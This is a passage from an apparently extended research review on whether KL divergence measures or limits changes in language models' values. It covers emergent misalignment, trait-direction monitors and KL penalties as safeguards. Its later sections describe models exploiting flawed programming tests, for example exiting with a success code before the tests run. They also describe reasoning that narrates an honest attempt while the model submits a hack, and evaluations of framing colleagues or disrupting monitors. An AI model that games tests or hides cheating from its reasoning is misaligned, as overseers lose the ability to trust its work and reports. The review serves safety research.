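They used GRPO to train Mistral and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful prompts, with responses scored for safety, and 1,000 harmless ones, with responses scored for helpfulness. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, without a KL penalty and apparently with supervised learning. They varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and in some runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

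Both rewards fell as KL from the safety-trained model grew. Most runs ended at or below 0.3 nats per token, and at about 0.3 the helpfulness reward nearly collapsed in every model. Larger models kept more of both rewards at a given KL. These results are the most direct evidence that KL can track safety behaviour. However, a model that is no longer helpful on ordinary prompts is broken in a general way, so only the part of the curve below 0.3 bears on values.

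In that range, how much safety a model lost at a given KL depended on how the developer had made it safe. The same team compared GRPO with its own method, FRPO, which trains a model to keep its reward under later fine-tuning. Across 48 fine-tuning settings on Mistral, the FRPO model kept a higher safety reward than the GRPO model at similar KL. The two models had been about equally safe before fine-tuning, and after training on GSM8K they were about equally accurate, at 56.2% and 55.5%.

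The mathematics behind FRPO suggests why. Among all policies within a KL of ρ from the starting model, the lowest possible average reward is approximately

$$\text{mean reward}-\sqrt{2\rho\times\text{variance of the reward}}$$

when ρ is small. The mean and variance are over the starting model's own responses. In these models the standard deviation was about 0.07, so a KL of 0.02 allows a fall of about 0.014. With a standard deviation of 0.3 it would allow 0.06. A model that is safe on average but occasionally gives a very unsafe answer has more to lose. Sabbaghi and colleagues use per-token KL for ρ, although the derivation is about whole responses. For a 100-token answer, 0.02 nats per token is 2 nats, and the formula, if it still held, would allow a fall of 0.14.

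FRPO's definition averages KL over the same prompts as the safety and helpfulness rewards. If the plots use that definition, they show a different KL from the one a laboratory would log while training on arithmetic.

### Misalignment that appears late

Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it then expressed a willingness to harm people. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how common the effect is and when it begins.

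They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, and they fine-tuned a copy of each on secure code. Each model then completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its copy trained on secure code. This comparison separates the effect of the insecure examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

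Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds tested, while three other models did so with one. In these seven runs, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had already reached 93% of the coding skill on average. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached that level after 8 of 40 steps, and its alignment score fell sharply afterwards. Progress on the coding task barely correlated with the alignment score (0.07 on average), so an engineer watching only the task would have seen a nearly finished run and missed the misalignment.

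Schreiber and Goldstein relate alignment to task skill and training steps, not to KL or entropy, so it is unknown whether KL kept rising during the later steps. They cite a 2025 analysis by Arnold and Lörch, which attributes only about 3% of the total change in behaviour to alignment and finds that alignment degrades last, after style and persona. If KL divides in a similar way, alignment would account for about 3 nats in a run with a total of 100, which would be hard to see on the KL curve.

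The two consistently affected models were also the only open instruction-tuned models with more than 200 billion parameters, while Sabbaghi and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion. A relationship between KL and safety in small models may not hold at the sizes where this kind of misalignment appears most reliably.

#### Early onset in other domains

When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned, on average after about 39% of task progress. Medical advice is closer than code to the subject of questions about harm, so the models may have needed to generalise less.

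Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases misalignment grew steadily as training loss fell, for example when they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same loss.

Training loss is related to KL, but to a different KL from the one in reinforcement learning logs. In supervised fine-tuning,

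$$\text{expected loss}=H(\text{data})+\text{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\pi)$$

where H(data) is the entropy of the example responses. A low loss means that the policy is close to its training examples. It doesn't measure the distance from the model at the start, which could be small if that model already gave similar answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether misaligned models had returned to pretrained behaviour. They scored the harmlessness of responses to individual questions before instruction tuning and after the harmful fine-tuning. The correlation between the scores averaged about 0.3, so a linear fit to the pretrained model's scores would explain roughly 9% of the variance in the misaligned models' scores across questions. The typical scores also differed in most of the larger comparisons. Some influence of the pretrained model seems to survive, but the misaligned models had not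 fully returned to its behaviour.

### Stances traced through post-training

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation on standard datasets usually changed stances less than supervised fine-tuning had. This may be because the preferred and rejected responses differed mostly in style and seldom in stance. Training on such pairs can increase a policy's KL by changing its tone or response length without changing what it recommends.

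To test whether the algorithms could change a model's stances at all, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs of responses, with one supporting a position and the other opposing it. They trained a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters to prefer the supporting response and, in separate runs, the opposing one. The table shows how the probability of supporting immigration changed in the runs that preferred support.

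| Method | Use of a reference model | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | KL penalty | 0.00 |
| DPO | Compares the policy's probabilities with the reference's | 0.53 |
| SimPO | None | 0.15 |

DPO and SimPO learn directly from preference pairs, while PPO uses a reward model. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty. When they varied the coefficient β, smaller values allowed larger changes in stance. Because they set β themselves, this is causal evidence that a KL penalty can limit changes in stance, at least when the training prompts concern those stances.

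The results are less consistent across methods. SimPO has no reference model but changed stances less than DPO, which has one. PPO with its KL penalty also raised support for immigration by 0.11 and for climate action by 0.20 on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, so the penalty does not always prevent drift. The study relates stances to the KL coefficient rather than to measured KL, and none of its models had reasoning training.

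In a 2026 post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind compared training stages in much larger models. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had gone through further stages including reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which a model could cheat, and the team also examined responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

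The two versions scored very similarly. If the later stages moved the models far from the fine-tuned ones, as reasoning training can, most of that movement had little effect on these tests. The post gives no KL values to check this, and the team does not claim that the result applies to other model families. If earlier production models wrote some of the fine-tuning examples, the fine-tuned versions could also have picked up habits that those models learned through reinforcement learning.

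### Harmful responses before and after reasoning training

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after RLVR on 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, using another language model to judge whether each response was harmful. Across all pairs of models, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR. Reasoning models made by supervised fine-tuning had a rate 24.8 points higher than their starting models.

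Averaging hides changes in both directions. These are the rates on the largest dataset, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3 | 14.9 |
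| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9 | 15.7 |

The large improvements came from a mathematics model that initially gave harmful responses to most of the prompts. The instruction-tuned models, which had more safety training to lose, all became slightly or moderately worse. The rise of 5.8 points in the 32-billion-parameter model is nearly four standard errors, but the same model changed by no more than 2.5 points on the other four datasets. That model was trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.001).

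Cho and colleagues also derive a condition for safety to stay the same. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the change in the safety score on a prompt is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\big(s,\,e^{g/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big]}$$

where s is the safety of a response, g is its chance of success at the rewarded task, and both averages are over the reference model's responses. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. On a dangerous request that earns no reward whatever the response, g is always zero, so the optimal policy is simply the reference model. The theory thus predicts no change at all on such requests. A network uses the same parameters for arithmetic and for dangerous requests, however, and the theory leaves this out. That is probably how the 32-billion-parameter model changed.

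Without independence, the paper limits the change by the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is related to KL but gives more weight to large increases in probability. For a policy that goes from 10% to 100% correct by keeping only its correct responses, the KL is 2.30 nats and this limit is 3. A safety score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1 anyway, so a limit of 3 would add no information.

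*Beyond SFT* (2025) offers some evidence on entropy, which it measures in reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a model may reconsider its approach. When several models followed the same text on a set of harmful prompts, the model trained by reinforcement learning had the lowest entropy at these words and the best safety scores. But that model's training rewarded safe responses, and a model certain to comply with harmful prompts would also have low entropy.

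No published study seems to have measured KL alongside either expressed values or refusals at successive checkpoints of a reasoning reinforcement learning run. Cho and colleagues come closest, but they report harmfulness before and after training without the KL each model reached. Until someone takes these measurements together, researchers can't use a rise in KL during such a run to estimate how much a model's stances or refusals will change.

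### Trait directions as a measure

Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can look for changes in them. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced one way to do this, persona vectors, in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that separates responses showing a trait, such as dishonesty, from responses that don't. After fine-tuning, researchers measure how far the model's activations have moved along that direction.

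Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extended this to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each with 30 questions. The difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt gives the trait direction d, scaled to length 1. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculated

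$$\text{drift along the trait}=(\bar h_{\text{now}}-\bar h_{\text{start}})\cdot d$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation over those prompts. A statistical model, fitted to four training datasets, then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested this monitor on three held-out datasets, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The monitor missed about four of these (1.8%) and raised about five false alarms on the other 251 (2.0%). In 20 of 24 harmful runs, it gave a warning at or before the first checkpoint above 6%. The paper describes the internal signal as appearing at about the same time as the bad answers, so the monitor's main advantage may be that it takes fewer resources than checking the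 answers themselves.

A single number derived from the trait directions worked less well than the seven separate drifts. Most of the drift lay along one axis, roughly from harmless and helpful towards power-seeking. Two Llama runs moved almost equally far along this axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The seven drifts distinguished the two runs. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on ordinary arithmetic also moved the model in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, but less far. KL has the same weakness to a greater degree because it combines every kind of change into one total.

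Trait directions can also be used to check the training data before fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers with varying degrees of error and used persona vectors to measure eight traits. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism grew most, and they grew more when the answers were more wrong. The same three traits also rose with the degree of error when the researchers ran the training data through the original model, before any fine-tuning. KL can't provide this early check, because it is zero until training changes the model.

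These results come from supervised fine-tuning, and the training method affects the measure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which a 32-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on insecure code. LoRA moved the activations towards the misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning on the same data moved them slightly or strongly the other way. Nghiem and colleagues found closely matching directions under both methods in their smaller models. Even there, the drift under full fine-tuning reached its final size within ten steps and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. A laboratory would therefore have to recalibrate the monitor before relying on it in a reasoning run.

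### Costs and blind spots

The measures differ in what they need at each checkpoint:

| Measure | What it detects | Cost per checkpoint | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged KL | Any change in probabilities on the training prompts, including wording | Reference probabilities for responses already sampled | Other prompts, and the direction of a change |
| Bhatia and colleagues' stance questions | Support, neutrality or opposition on 11 topics | 2,750 responses, each judged by GPT-4o | Other topics, and conduct outside opinion questions |
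| Schreiber and Goldstein's completions | Broadly harmful inclinations | 720 completions, each scored by a language model | Changes between acceptable positions |
| Nghiem and colleagues' trait directions | Movement along seven chosen traits | One pass over 115 prompts, with no responses to generate | Traits that nobody chose |

The trait monitor also needs calibration runs beforehand, in which developers generate and judge responses in the usual way. Outsiders can ask a closed model stance questions, but they can't read its activations or compute its KL.

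### A changed answer or a changed value

A different answer to one question is weak evidence of a different value, because answers can vary by chance. If a model answers each of 550 questions five times and supports a position half the time, it will support the position all five times on about 17 questions. A model may also change its answer because it has learned a false fact. After training on bad medical advice, it may recommend a dangerous dose because it wrongly believes the dose is safe, even if it cares about the patient as much as before. Bhatia and colleagues average over 50 questions on each topic, which reduces the effect of chance and of any single fact.

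*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether it will refuse, and applied it throughout the model's reasoning. In reasoning models with poor safety results, the refusal score dropped abruptly at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Removing the reasoning made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. Phi and the thinking version of Qwen3, which did better on safety tests, had little or no drop.

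A model like this still has an internal signal that favours refusal, but its answers don't follow it. If values are what a model tends to recommend, refuse and prefer, a lasting fall in its refusals is still a change in values. Whether the signal survives matters to a developer, because if it does, correcting the last steps of the reasoning may restore the refusals. KL measured on harmful prompts would reflect the switch from refusing to complying, but would not show whether the internal signal had survived.

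## Experiments that use a KL penalty to limit misaligned behaviour

Researchers can use KL to limit a model's drift as well as to measure it. Emergent misalignment is a convenient test because they can measure the narrow harmful behaviour a model learns from the data separately from the broad misalignment that comes with it. If a KL penalty stops the broad misalignment, limiting drift can protect at least some of the model's values.

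### A penalty on the harmful examples

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for safeguards that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets with subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each training set had 5,400 examples, and the model saw each example once. The loss was

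$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\text{KL}$$

The first term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term compares the model with its original version on the same harmful examples. It needs little extra memory, because the team trained with LoRA and could get the original model's predictions by switching off the added parameters.

The researchers then gave the model 24 open-ended prompts on unrelated subjects. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The researchers also used 30 unseen questions from the training subject to measure how well the model had learned the narrow task. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on both sets for λ = 0.1.

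| Training | Legal: general | Legal: narrow | Medical: general | Medical: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Harmful examples only | 25.29 | 22.73 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| With KL penalty | 2.21 | 8.73 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| With penalty on activation distance | 26.75 | 22.03 | 20.21 | 51.27 |
| With 5% selected safe examples | 0.79 | 21.73 | 1.48 | 52.35 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment after both legal and medical training. It worked about as well for security advice and insecure code. In the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, it cut general misalignment from 40.83% to 5.83% after legal training and from 35.42% to 2.50% after medical training.

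Each figure comes from a single run. The paper reports the legal result for λ = 0.1 twice, once as 2.21% and once as 2.96%, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Both are far below 25.29%.

The penalty on activation distance discourages changes in the model's internal activations. It had almost no effect on general or narrow misalignment at any of the five strengths tested. Since it didn't slow the learning of bad advice, it was probably too weak to constrain the model, and the result is weak evidence about whether keeping activations close to the original would protect the model's values.

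In the smaller model, adding safe examples to the training data limited misalignment at least as well as the KL penalty did, without hurting performance on the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers to which the original model assigned much higher probability than several deliberately misaligned models did. They also filtered out refusals, which had made the model less coherent. In the larger model, adding 5% of such examples left 7.89% general misalignment after medical training, more than the KL penalty did. Developers can therefore prevent most of the misalignment without a KL penalty.

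#### Varying the strength

The same team also varied λ in the smaller model:

| λ | Legal: general (%) | Legal: narrow (%) | Medical: general (%) | Medical: narrow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.29 | 22.73 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 23.50 | 22.10 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 18.38 | 19.57 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.96 | 9.20 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

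As the penalty increased, general misalignment fell before narrow misalignment did. At λ = 0.03, the medical model gave about half as many misaligned answers to general questions but just as much bad medical advice. A penalty strong enough to remove general misalignment almost completely also stopped the model from learning most of the narrow task.

A λ of 0.01 hardly changed the legal result. Reasoning recipes that keep a KL penalty often use a much smaller coefficient, such as DeepSeek's 0.001 or NVIDIA's 0.0001. The coefficients aren't directly comparable, because a supervised loss and a reinforcement learning objective have different scales. Still, these results give no evidence that such a weak penalty would do much to protect a model's values.

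### Harmless learning that the penalty blocks

A KL penalty doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. To show this, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, + means multiply and × means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 becomes (4 × 2) + (4 ÷ 2) − 2, which equals 8 instead of the usual 10.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of the problems with redefined symbols. With the KL penalty, it solved 0% to 1%, the same as before training. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the model trained with the penalty solved 48% of the problems, compared with 37% for the model trained without the penalty.

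The size of λ doesn't by itself explain this failure. Suppose a problem calls for a token to which the original model gives probability p, and training raises this to q. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the loss at that position is

$$-\ln q+\lambda\Big[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\Big]$$

For p = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, this is lowest when q is about 0.89. A model that reached this optimum would have learned the new meaning fairly well. The effective penalty coefficient may have been larger than λ, since the paper's formula doesn't specify whether the KL is summed or averaged over tokens. If the code summed it over a 50-token answer while averaging the ordinary loss, the effective coefficient would be 5 and the best q only about 0.03. Training may also have stopped before the model reached the optimum.

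The penalty did not reduce performance on a more realistic task. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored zero, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6% and fine-tuning with the penalty reached 44.6%. The answers are extracts from the text, so the original model may already have given many of the right words a reasonable probability once the answer format was specified. Answers to redefined arithmetic problems cannot be extracted in this way. How much the penalty impairs learning therefore seems to depend on how improbable the required behaviour was to the original model, and the researchers consider its effect on real tasks an open question.

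They also ran a small reinforcement learning test. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 1,000 school arithmetic problems and measured accuracy on 100 others, averaging over three seeds:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 90.7 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 87.7 |
| GRPO, β = 0.3 | 78.3 |
| GRPO, β = 1 | 61.3 |

A β of 0.1 is a hundred times DeepSeek's value, yet it lowered accuracy by only three points here. On problems that the starting model already solves two times out of three, developers may be able to use a much stronger penalty than usual with little loss of accuracy. But this test measured only accuracy and involved no harmful training, so it doesn't show whether the penalty preserves the model's values during reinforcement learning.

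### A penalty on other subjects

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used a KL penalty to try to train a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. They wanted to find out why fine-tuning usually produces a generally misaligned model instead.

Soligo and colleagues first tried mixing bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, but they explained in a 2025 talk with the same title that this didn't work. General misalignment appeared even when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice, and with fewer bad examples the model learned neither behaviour well. Kaczér and colleagues had more success with mixing, but their safe examples were general instructions, and they counted a large reduction in general misalignment as a success, whereas Soligo and colleagues wanted none at all.

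They then trained on bad medical advice while penalising KL from the original chat model on other subjects, such as finance. GPT-4o wrote the text for the penalty by turning each medical question, with its correct and incorrect answers, into a counterpart with a similar structure in another subject. The penalty applied to both the correct and the incorrect answers. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. Without the penalty, models gave bad advice on about 60% of the medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of the general ones.

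The choice of prompts explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the harmful examples, where it opposed the answers the model was being trained to give. Soligo and colleagues applied it to other text, which left the medical answers free to change. The protection also extended to the general test questions, which weren't part of the penalised text. The exact percentages aren't comparable because the teams used different data and models.

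The usual KL penalty in reasoning training resembles Kaczér and colleagues' version because it applies to the problems the model is learning to solve. A developer who wants a model to reason differently while keeping its values could instead compute the penalty on questions about those values. This would take extra computation and a suitable set of questions, though Soligo and colleagues' experiment suggests the set needn't include every question that matters.

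#### Why training returns to general misalignment

When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training on the medical examples, the narrow model became generally misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues cite this as evidence that the defence is fragile. A short period of training without the penalty can undo the protection, so a laboratory that applies the penalty in one stage would need to keep it or retest the model in later stages that use similar data.

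Soligo and colleagues found three differences that may explain the return. The general solution fitted the medical examples better with a smaller change to the parameters. Adding noise to the learned parameters damaged it less. It also had a larger effect on the model's predictions of pretraining text for a parameter change of a given size. The general solution may be easier to learn because the model doesn't have to work out whether each question is medical before giving a bad answer.

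The effect on pretraining text suggests that the base model had already learned something like a general pattern of bad behaviour, which the fine-tuning made more likely. If so, emergent misalignment would draw on the pretrained prior while overturning the values that alignment training had added. The researchers caution in their talk that they ran no pretraining experiments and haven't tested whether their measures can predict how a model will generalise.

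The generally misaligned models had about twice the KL of the narrowly misaligned ones, on both medical and general questions. This could explain why general misalignment fell first when Kaczér and colleagues increased λ. A KL penalty applied only to medical text would favour the narrow solution if that solution also changes medical answers less than the general one does.

A weak KL penalty can hide misalignment without removing it. Some of Soligo and colleagues' models trained with a lower penalty coefficient gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the learned parameters. These models had learned the general behaviour too weakly for it to show in their answers. At higher coefficients, scaling up the parameters did not produce misaligned answers.

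*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a penalty that weakens during fine-tuning to suppress subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. The timing and strength of the penalty affect how well the model learns the task and how strongly it acquires the trait. What happened when Soligo and colleagues removed their penalty suggests that the trait may come back if the data still favour it once the penalty is weak.

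### Reward hacking with and without a penalty

The misalignment results described so far all come from supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model can become misaligned by learning to cheat on its tasks. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to exploit flawed programming tests also behaved badly on unrelated evaluations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and varied the KL penalty in some runs.

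They used DAPO with an optional KL term to train two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems. The tests had three known weaknesses, one of which let a program exit with a success code before any test had run. In these runs, the system prompt described the weaknesses and told the model not to exploit them. With β at 0, 0.005 or 0.02, the models still learned to exploit them in most cases.

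The researchers then evaluated checkpoints on several tests of misalignment, including whether a model would frame a colleague or disrupt a system that monitors it. These are some of the results, in percentages:

| Model | β | Overall misalignment score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 0 | 4.0 | 18 | 1 |
| Olmo 7B | 0.02 | 4.3 | 18 | 2 |
| Olmo 32B, one style of prompt | 0 | 8.6 | 24 | 27 |
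| Olmo 32B, same style of prompt | 0.1 | 4.4 | 16 | 10 |

The penalty made no difference to the smaller model, while the larger model's score was about half as high with a β of 0.1. That was the strongest penalty in the sweep, but the run that used it had one of the sweep's three highest scores, so misalignment did not fall steadily as β rose. The figures also come from runs that the researchers selected as the most misaligned. They chose most checkpoints by hand, just after reward hacking had peaked.

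A penalty might help in two ways, and these runs don't show which is responsible. Olmo 32B learned to hack faster with a lower β, so a strong penalty may reduce misalignment by delaying the hacking that leads to it. Or the model may hack just as much while the penalty keeps that behaviour from spreading to other situations. Comparing models that hack the same amount would distinguish these explanations, but it would take several seeds because the overall scores are so low.

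#### Hacking behind honest reasoning

At β = 0.02, the penalty also had the unwelcome effect of making the Olmo models more likely to describe an honest attempt at the problem in their reasoning and then submit a hack. Without the penalty, they more often discussed the hack openly. The team later repeated the comparison on Olmo 32B with more seeds and saw the same pattern.

The KL penalty may explain this, because a policy that changes only the submitted program may diverge much less from the reference model than one that also rewrites a long passage of reasoning to discuss cheating. When both earn the same reward, the penalty favours the policy whose reasoning still resembles the reference model's.

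Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model which hacks without discussing it may have memorised the trick, which could explain why it becomes less misaligned elsewhere. They also say that misleading reasoning may make misalignment harder to detect. If so, the evaluation may have missed some misalignment, and this could account for part of any fall in the measured score.

Errors in the gradient of the KL penalty can also distort comparisons between values of β. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that such errors have spread to widely used training libraries, including TRL. Golechha and colleagues built their training code on TRL, but it's unknown whether the errors affected their runs.

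### What a successful penalty implies about a KL reading

The fine-tuning experiments are good evidence that limiting change can protect values. When researchers applied a KL penalty, general misalignment fell in all four domains and at both model sizes. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments on political stances, in which smaller values of β allowed larger changes, also support this. However, these results don't establish that KL measures how much a model's values have changed.

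A KL penalty limits every kind of change on the prompts where it applies. In Kaczér and colleagues' legal experiment, it reduced misalignment, but it also cut incoherent answers to general questions from 22.67% to 2.25% and stopped the model from learning new meanings for arithmetic symbols. A large KL in a run without the penalty could therefore come from misalignment, incoherence or learning a new task.

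The arithmetic task shows that KL could be high even when the learned behaviour is harmless. A model that has learned to multiply when it sees a plus sign would have a high KL on those problems, since the original model almost never multiplies there, but Kaczér and colleagues treat the task as harmless. The Olmo results suggest that KL could also fail to reveal a serious problem, because a policy can start cheating while most of its reasoning stays close to the reference model's.

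A KL measurement is more informative when everything else stays the same. In Soligo and colleagues' experiment, the generally misaligned models had about twice the KL of the narrow ones after training on the same bad advice. But an engineer with only one run has no narrow model for comparison, and training a narrow model for longer could also double its KL without making it generally misaligned.

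The choice of prompts matters for measuring KL as well as for penalising it. Training on the legal examples raised the rate of misaligned answers to the general questions from 0.08% to 25.29%, which by the frequency bound requires a KL of at least 1.24 nats on those questions. A KL near zero on the general questions would therefore have ruled out such a change, but no KL measured on the legal examples could have done so.

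Kaczér and colleagues report misalignment for each λ but not the KL that each model reached, and Golechha and colleagues likewise compare misalignment with β rather than KL. To test whether KL can identify a change in a model's values, researchers would need to publish each model's KL on both training prompts and general questions, for harmful and harmless tasks. If a harmless task produced the same KL as a harmful one, researchers could not tell the two apart from KL alone.

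### The penalty preserves whatever the reference model does

Kaczér and colleagues assume that the original model is aligned. This was reasonable for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave misaligned answers to only 0.08% of the general prompts before training. But the KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model whether or not that model is aligned. If a misaligned model were fine-tuned on good advice, with its original version as the reference, the penalty would resist the improvement.

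A reference model can acquire faults before reinforcement learning starts. In another part of their experiment, Golechha and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking. This training alone raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. The team used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning that followed. A penalty with these models as references would have pulled the policies back towards models that were already more misaligned than the originals.

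Base models pose the same problem as references for reasoning training. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, mathematics training reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's high rate of harmful responses. A strong KL penalty on the harmful prompts would have preserved the model's inherited values and kept that rate near its starting level.

An instruction-tuned reference would preserve more of what alignment training added, including any political leaning or excessive caution that came with it. Developers therefore need to test the reference model's behaviour before relying on a penalty. They can't detect its faults from the logged KL, because a policy that matches the reference exactly, faults included, has a KL of zero.
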